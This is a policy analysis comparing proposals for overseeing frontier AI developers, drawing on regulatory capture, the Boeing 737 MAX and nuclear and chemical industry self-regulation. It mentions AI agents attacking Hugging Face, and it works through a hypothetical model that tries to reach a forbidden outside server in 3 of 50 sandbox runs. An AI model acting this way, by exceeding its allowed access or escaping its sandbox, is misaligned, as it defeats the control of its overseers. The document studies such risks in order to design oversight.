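*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes much less government involvement. Participation would be voluntary, and private bodies authorised and supervised by the government would verify that participating developers met a heightened standard of care. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models.

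Ball expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly. Nobody knows the best way to check a frontier developer, so he wants several private bodies to try different methods. They would examine whole companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly. Several legal definitions based on model size also failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from extra training at the end. A private body could also pass safety findings between rivals that fear an antitrust suit if they talk directly.

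The legal protection might not attract the right companies, though. It covers misuse by customers, which played no part when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer whose main risk comes from its own testing would gain little by signing up. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on private assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405.

Competing assessors also have an incentive to be lenient, because developers can choose whichever assessor asks the fewest questions. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, with the government deciding who may assess. Anthropic went further in June 2026, proposing a federal law that would require large developers to use an independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators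 would prevent "evaluator shopping". ARI's government-assigned second verifier would also make shopping around harder. Evaluators without financial ties to developers would still need an income, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* leaves it to governments and industry to ensure they have one.

### Government tests before release

CAISI already tests frontier models, but only when developers agree. A few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed making the tests compulsory. Congress would first make CAISI permanent and give it money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI could handle the work, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI before public release. CAISI would test what each model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and recommend fixes.

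The developer would decide whether to release a model, and CAISI could not block it. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. CAISI would face a legal deadline, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Under that deadline, a government that underfunded CAISI would be letting models through untested. OpenAI says the deadline protects frequent, gradual releases, which it considers useful for safety, and warns against making any single institution the gatekeeper. It also thinks CAISI must build expertise before taking on more duties. These are fair reasons to start with modest powers, but they don't explain why CAISI should never be able to stop a model.

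Events in the summer of 2026 exposed another gap in OpenAI's plan. The plan would require companies to report critical incidents involving deployed models, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review internal use, so they might have found the problem eventually.

OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Unlike Ball, it would keep companies liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption for those that follow the rules.

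### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests of a finished model show little about how its developer trained it or uses it internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, published by The Indian Express, he argued that laws take time and that voluntary standards will work better if somebody can verify them. Anthropic committed to this at once, and the White House accord later encouraged similar steps across the industry.

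On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The METR staff still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

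Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact information in a few categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not what was removed. Other evaluators get less access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access and reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

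A separate METR review of Anthropic, which began before the embedded scheme, suggests how much the deletions can matter. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers had to trust METR's judgement more than METR would have liked. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He may be right, but the same reasoning could keep the most important evidence out of every future report.

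Staffing is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic is in early talks with other evaluators, but it also chooses them. Congressman Ted Lieu made a more basic objection in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), saying that evaluators will have limited effect if a company cannot control its models. He asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off.

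### Laws that could stop training

By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop a model, even one that a company used only internally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
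2. A government agency or approved private testers would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release under clear procedures.
3. Developers would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The authorities could extend the wait.
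5. Models above set levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop the training or use of those that failed.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human involvement. Human researchers would study the new model during this period. Unlike OpenAI in June, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

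Anthropic has taken some steps of its own, which it can reverse at any time. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

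Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute for AI law, agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block only models that threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei promises to make passing his principles into law one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it in public, which would be a fair test of that promise.

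Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind competitors, and points to the cost of its own pause in September. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

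OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

If a model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product would be 1/256 and the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model would have a lower perplexity.

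Perplexity is easy to calculate but hard to use as the basis for an industry-wide rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because the scores come from the company's internal code. Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also does not specify who would enforce the limits. Bill Gates has called for a standalone regulator.

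### The designs compared

The table shows what each plan would change in practice. "Implied" marks a consequence that follows from the design.

| Design | Who pays | Access | Who can stop a release | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's research project | Federal government | Companies' confidential plans; the riskiest training takes place in government data centres | Project officials, for the riskiest models (implied) | Plans stay confidential; academics can study large models |
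| Sentinel | British government, later with partners | Code and model details, at first by pledge | Member governments, for models supplied to them (implied) | Some tests; others stay secret |
| Belfield's allied project | Allied governments and companies (implied) | The partners train the models themselves | The partners (implied) | Little technical detail, because of tight security (implied) |
| Ball's certification | Developers (implied) | The whole company, if it signs up | The developer | Information about models, tests and risks |
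| OpenAI's June plan | Government for CAISI; developers for annual audits | The model and its safeguards before release; periodic checks of internal use | The developer | CAISI's findings and the developer's response |
| METR at Anthropic | METR must be financially independent of Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, with exceptions | Anthropic | METR's reports, with deletions |
| Anthropic's proposals for a law | Developers engage evaluators; government and industry secure their funding | Similar to an employee's | Public authorities, which can also stop training | Risk reports and serious incidents |

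### A failed test a week before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model next Monday. Testers ask it 50 times to repair some software in a sandbox. In three of those runs, it tries to reach an outside server, which its instructions forbid. The company has already told its customers the launch date, but its engineers need a month to find the cause.

Under Ball's plan, the private assessor would decide whether the company still met the standard of care. If the assessor refused certification, the company could still launch right away, but without legal protection. If a month's delay would cost $50 million and lawyers expected misuse claims to cost $10 million, a company that considered only money would launch. The assessor's influence would therefore depend on how often people sue and how much they win.

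Under OpenAI's June plan, CAISI would report the three runs and recommend a delay. The company could still launch on Monday, but it would have to publish the finding and explain its decision. A bank that planned to give the model access to its systems might cancel. If CAISI wanted more tests but its deadline fell on Friday, the company could launch before the tests were finished.

Under Amodei's November principles, embedded evaluators might learn of the result the same day and find out whether staff had seen similar behaviour earlier in training. The authorities could block both the launch and the model's use inside the company, since a model that tries to leave its sandbox is dangerous there even before launch. But they would have to decide quickly and with little evidence. Three failures in 50 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 17%, and no law can set in advance an acceptable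 rate for every task. The model would launch on schedule if the authorities waited for certainty. Blocking every doubtful model, however, would teach developers to run fewer tests unless the law required them.

### Whether slowing down is enough

Some critics think even the power to block models would not be enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, according to Common Dreams, that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. If so, checking one model at a time may legitimize dangerous development. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that Amodei's proposal would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically and that its waiting periods are too short.

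A rough calculation shows when Yoon's criticism of the waiting period is strongest. Suppose today's models let researchers work twice as fast as they would without AI, and a new model would let them work 2.2 times as fast. During a 75-day wait, they would do 150 days' worth of unaided work instead of the 165 possible with the new model. They would make up the difference in about a week once the wait ended. If the new model instead let them work four times as fast, they would fall 150 days' worth of unaided work behind and need more than five weeks to catch up. The wait therefore does little to slow research when models improve steadily, but slows it much more when a new model brings a sudden jump.

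Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his September essay, he argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

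Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that fear of authoritarian states does not justify rejecting a pause that includes them. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the technology can be safe, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He supports the legislative principles but worries about enforcement, because a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but tells readers little. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's SB 53 and kept another for its own use.

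## How companies or politicians can come to control the body that checks AI

A regulator with the legal power to stop a model may still choose not to use that power. One reason is regulatory capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. Economists usually trace the idea to George Stigler's 1971 work, although he never used the phrase in that work, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

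### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, claimed that industries usually obtain their own regulation and mostly benefit from it. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer this protection to cash, because newcomers would soon arrive to share any subsidy. His example was the American quota on imported oil. It cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, but by his figures the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash.

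Voters tolerate such policies because they cost each person little. The $5 billion cost came to $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, hardly enough to campaign over, whereas a large refiner had millions at stake. ProMarket (2021) describes how the smaller, better organised side wins by lobbying, paying for election campaigns and offering officials jobs after they leave politics.

Stigler tested his theory on trucks, which in the early 1930s were taking business from the railways. He found that states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were short, since trucks competed best over short distances. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. But limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. A government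 that only wanted to protect its roads would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so the study shows that industries influence rules, not that they always get their way. An essay in ProMarket likewise says Stigler's main claim goes too far.

### Three routes to capture

An overseer can depend too much on the companies' information. Even when everyone acts in good faith, an official who has seen only a company's summary of a test will tend to judge the risk as the company does. New York State launched an AI testing centre in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists and access to a $500 million computing partnership. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

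Staff can also move between the overseer and the companies. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, and one who used to work there may share its assumptions. But the people who move between the two are often the best qualified. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at CAISI, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

Lobbying can weaken the rules before the overseer applies them, which limits what even an honest, well-informed evaluator can do. According to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, the June 2026 order asks for up to 30 days of voluntary review, down from 90 in a draft, after some in the industry pushed for 14.

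### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, leaves much of its checking to the companies it regulates. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* explains that a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization lets companies such as Boeing carry out safety checks that they would normally have to seek from the FAA. The Boeing employees who do this work act on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them, and the faults they are supposed to find could delay its aircraft.

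The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some critical situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilots' input. Pilots didn't know about MCAS, and a fault in a single sensor could set it off. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A diver later died searching for the victims. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people.

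Congress investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture. AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that, in several cases, Boeing employees who acted for the FAA failed to pass on important safety information. Some had raised their concerns inside Boeing.

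In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal properly with new technology in an old model. The FAA also didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA engineers struggled to both certify aircraft and supervise Boeing, and the scheme for delegating work to Boeing staff did not ensure that they were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

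These accounts lead to different remedies. The FAA needed better information if it was mainly ignorant, but that would not have been enough if it was captured, because officials would still have given Boeing the benefit of the doubt. The inspector general's findings mostly support ignorance, but the FAA's conduct between the crashes is harder to explain that way. It learned more about MCAS after the Lion Air crash and still let the aircraft fly until the second crash.

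The inquiry led to a bipartisan law, as the chairs of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted in February 2021. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 still lets the FAA delegate checks to manufacturers, but under stricter rules. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems. The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Before the FAA delegates checks on a critical new feature, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against the employees who act for the FAA, but that managers could still punish them through pay and lay-off rankings. A company can therefore keep considerable influence over inspectors it employs, even with a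 law against interference.

### Which faults a joint AI body would share

A joint safety body would be most likely to repeat the conflict between the FAA engineers' two duties. Suppose a government scientist spends six months working with a developer on a method for detecting deceptive models. If she then has to judge whether the developer's next model is safe, she will be assessing her own method and people she may want to work with again. A body that does both research and oversight would need separate staff for each.

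AI developers change their models constantly, so a body that examined only new releases would miss most of the changes, which could include new features. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require another government review after "substantial modifications" to a model. Somebody would have to decide what counts as substantial, and the developer would know most about the change.

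None of the main proposals would let a developer's own employees approve a model on the government's behalf. The White House accord comes closest because its signatories, according to CNA, agreed to form internal teams and hire their own external auditors by 31 December 2026.

A joint AI body would also face two problems that the FAA did not have. Developers cannot always explain their models' behaviour, whereas Boeing's engineers could have explained how MCAS worked. The FAA could also ground the 737 MAX, as it did after the second crash, but CAISSI (formerly CAISI) has no comparable power over a model.

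### Political control of the American testing centre

Politicians can take over an overseer for reasons unrelated to the industry's interests, such as hiding bad news or punishing a company they dislike. The public again loses an independent judgement, though this is not capture in Stigler's sense.

The White House has repeatedly intervened in CAISI's work. In April 2026 it removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.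 A White House spokeswoman responded that the whole administration was working closely together.

The next step was to change whom the staff answer to. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a 12 October report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

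On 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that, according to two former government officials, officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks.

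There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a test result, but the centre no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders would have little chance of finding out if it had. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

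Politicians can also ignore the findings. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models a few days before the government restricted access to them. Transformer reports that these tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among officials and business leaders close to the president. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Engadget that an opaque procedure would let any administration use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. Developers have reason to fear this too. OpenAI has asked officials to preserve the centre's powers, which suggests that companies do not always want a weak overseer.

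### Karpf's case against letting AI executives set the pace

Other critics worry more about control by the companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's September call for embedded evaluators. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was then leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks the company would revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

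Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent when the developers pay so much more. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk, he expects them to apply to Anthropic eventually. If they earn as much, he expects the money to come from the same funders who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

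He also accuses Anthropic of favouring only regulation that gives it an advantage, because it wants the government to require everyone to do the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Rules can give some companies an advantage whatever their supporters intend. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of the US bank reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. An audit costing $5 million a year would use 1% of the revenue of an AI company earning $500 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion.

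Still, lawmakers can exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, as New York does with its revenue threshold. Small firms can also win favorable rules when there are many of them. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. The most disadvantaged companies are probably the few just above a threshold, which have to meet the same requirements as much richer rivals.

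The best reply to Karpf on evaluators is that independent outsiders, such as New York's centre, can't examine a model that a company keeps to itself. An evaluator working inside Anthropic at least has a chance of noticing problems there. Delegating safety checks to company-paid inspectors has also worked in aviation for long periods, and the inspector general's report on the 737 MAX began by calling the FAA's historical safety record excellent. That record doesn't show how much delegation contributed, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that such inspectors always fail.

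Aviation does support Karpf's central point, because the FAA's delegated inspectors work under a regulator that can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet. Amodei's November principles for a law moved towards that position. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end its evaluators' access at any time.

### Protecting the overseer

*Separate funding.* Developers could pay a fee fixed by law into a common fund, so that an evaluator would not lose income by upsetting one of them. Under the accord, each company instead chooses and pays its own auditor. Relying on government money can also weaken an evaluator. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and says that UK AISI has almost six times as much. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is decent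 evidence that more money helps, but not that separate funding does, since UK AISI also depends on its government's budget.

*The right to publish.* The centre stopped publishing because officials could tell it to. A law could instead require it to publish each assessment within a set time, with dangerous details in a classified annex. The US government crash-tests cars itself and publishes the data, so buyers can compare cars without relying on the manufacturers. AI test results are harder to publish safely, because a description of how a model helped build a weapon could help someone build one.

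*Fixed terms.* Burns might have lasted longer than four days as director if directors could be dismissed only for misconduct. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. But in 2020 the US Supreme Court struck down similar protection from dismissal for the head of a consumer finance agency, and protecting the director may not be enough. During the pandemic that year, the White House placed two political appointees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, while its director stayed in office. Associated Press' *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info* reports that one of them became acting chief of staff, although it was unclear how far they affected the agency's work. Protection would therefore have to cover the scientists and the publication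 process too.

*Limits on job changes.* A law could make evaluators wait a year or two before joining a company they have assessed. By Karpf's figures, an evaluator who earned $80,000 would gain $320,000 a year by moving to Anthropic, or $1.6 million over five years. Waiting one year would cost at most a fifth of that, so a short ban would delay moves but evaluators would still be tempted to make them. A long ban might deter the specialists the body needs most. A ban of any length would have done nothing about Boeing's delegated inspectors, who already worked for the company. The case for these limits rests more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence that they have worked, and higher pay for evaluators would probably help more.

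A second evaluator helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If two such evaluators each miss a dangerous behaviour 30% of the time, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If both rely on the same company summary, adding the second may hardly help. Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX, so they didn't catch the fault before the crashes. But after the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. A second AI evaluator would need its own access to the models, and in some cases security clearances. Gottheimer says in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. These organisations could still check the government's work on everything that isn't secret, which would make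 it harder for a White House to hide a bad result.

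## Why companies accept joint rules when law threatens

Most AI evaluators can work only where companies give them access, so even a well-protected overseer needs companies to have a reason to cooperate. Companies in other industries have sometimes accepted strict checks that no law required, often because they expected that refusing would lead to a law that cost them more to follow.

### What a company will pay to avoid a law

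*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a contest between companies and the people who want to regulate them. Those people must spend time and money to organise and lobby. If companies voluntarily improve their conduct, a law would add less, and at some point campaigning for it is no longer worth the effort.

Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 60% chance of passing. The company's expected cost is 60. If regulating itself would cut the chance to 20%, its expected cost would fall to 20, so it will pay up to 40 for self-regulation. In general:

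*most it will pay = cost of the law × (chance of the law without self-regulation − chance with it)*

Now suppose public attention fades, and the chance of a law drops to 10% even if the company does nothing. Self-regulation can then save the company at most 10, so it will pay no more than that. A company that promised to spend 40 while people were angry now has a reason to break its promise. Something similar happened after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Oil companies promised significant funding for research on dealing with spills, but the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill found that they soon forgot those commitments (*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report).

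A company has less reason to accept rules when several companies have to act together. Suppose a law would cost each of five companies 100, and each company that joins a common scheme lowers the chance of the law by 8 percentage points. If all five join, the chance falls from 60% to 20%, which saves each company an expected 40. If membership costs 30, each comes out 10 ahead. But a company's own decision to join saves it only 8, so it does better by staying out, whatever the others do. The threat of a law therefore gives an industry a reason to regulate itself without stopping individual companies from free-riding.

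Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut releases more when membership was higher. This supports the theory, but conservationists can also boycott or sue a company. Innes and Sam (2008) list both as possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, along with hopes of fewer inspections and of stricter standards that would hurt rivals more. The test therefore shows that organised public concern affects companies, but not that they respond only to the threat of a law.

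### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best-known success of self-regulation followed an accident. In 1979 the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards, but also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. Two months later, in December, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

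In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews, Joseph Rees found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". The title refers to the utilities' position afterwards, when one badly run plant could ruin the whole industry and each utility therefore had a stake in how the others ran theirs.

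The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, checking equipment and watching how people worked. INPO paid its own staff about as much as the industry would, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

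INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. Around 40% of plants got a 1, and only 10 to 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Bad grades also cost the utilities money. They insured their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could look at the grades and charged less to insure well-rated plants. It required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight, which no utility had ever tried to do.

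INPO had no legal power over the utilities, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did. At Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems starting in December 1984, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors and letters but did not get an adequate response. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's letters probably would not have achieved this without the NRC.

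The industry's safety record improved a great deal over INPO's first 30 years. According to the oil spill commission, plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every utility joined and there are no non-members to compare. During the same years, the NRC tightened its own rules, and operators gained experience with reactors whose designs hardly changed. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent emergency shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is off.

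INPO keeps its grades secret, and its officials told Congress's auditors that publishing them would make utilities defensive and less candid. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports that about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case involved badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. INPO's warnings, unlike the NRC's notices, were not public, so utilities learned that other plants might have the same problem but people living near those plants did not.

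GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But the campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas it examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

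### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following year the Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that later spread to more than 50 countries. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable view of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such programmes, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

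Responsible Care required every member of the association to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to do, but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required ongoing reductions in waste but let each company choose which waste to reduce and by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

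In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by the size of spill that triggered emergency rules, giving more weight to chemicals with lower limits. The limit was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what each facility would normally emit for its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its emissions were above or below that level.

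Companies that emitted more than was normal for their sector were more likely to be members. Members didn't improve faster than non-members after joining, and in King and Lenox's simpler analysis they improved more slowly. A stricter analysis, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect in either direction, but few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little data for detecting one.

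The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credits most of the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production.

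The study has a gap that matters for AI. It measured routine pollution, not major accidents like Bhopal, which are too rare to show up in such a comparison. Members might have become better at preventing accidents. But a programme that made no visible difference to pollution, which companies could measure every year, is unlikely to have greatly reduced a risk that is much harder to measure.

The industry later replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

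### Why one worked better

| | INPO, around 2010 | Responsible Care in the US, 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from another member's accident | Severe | Severe |
| Members | 26 utilities | About 180 companies |
| Who checked | Outside teams, including staff from other utilities | Each company checked itself |
| Penalties | A bad grade in front of other executives; higher insurance premiums | Expulsion, which the association never used |
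| Regulator behind the rules | The NRC, which could close a plant | None enforced the codes |

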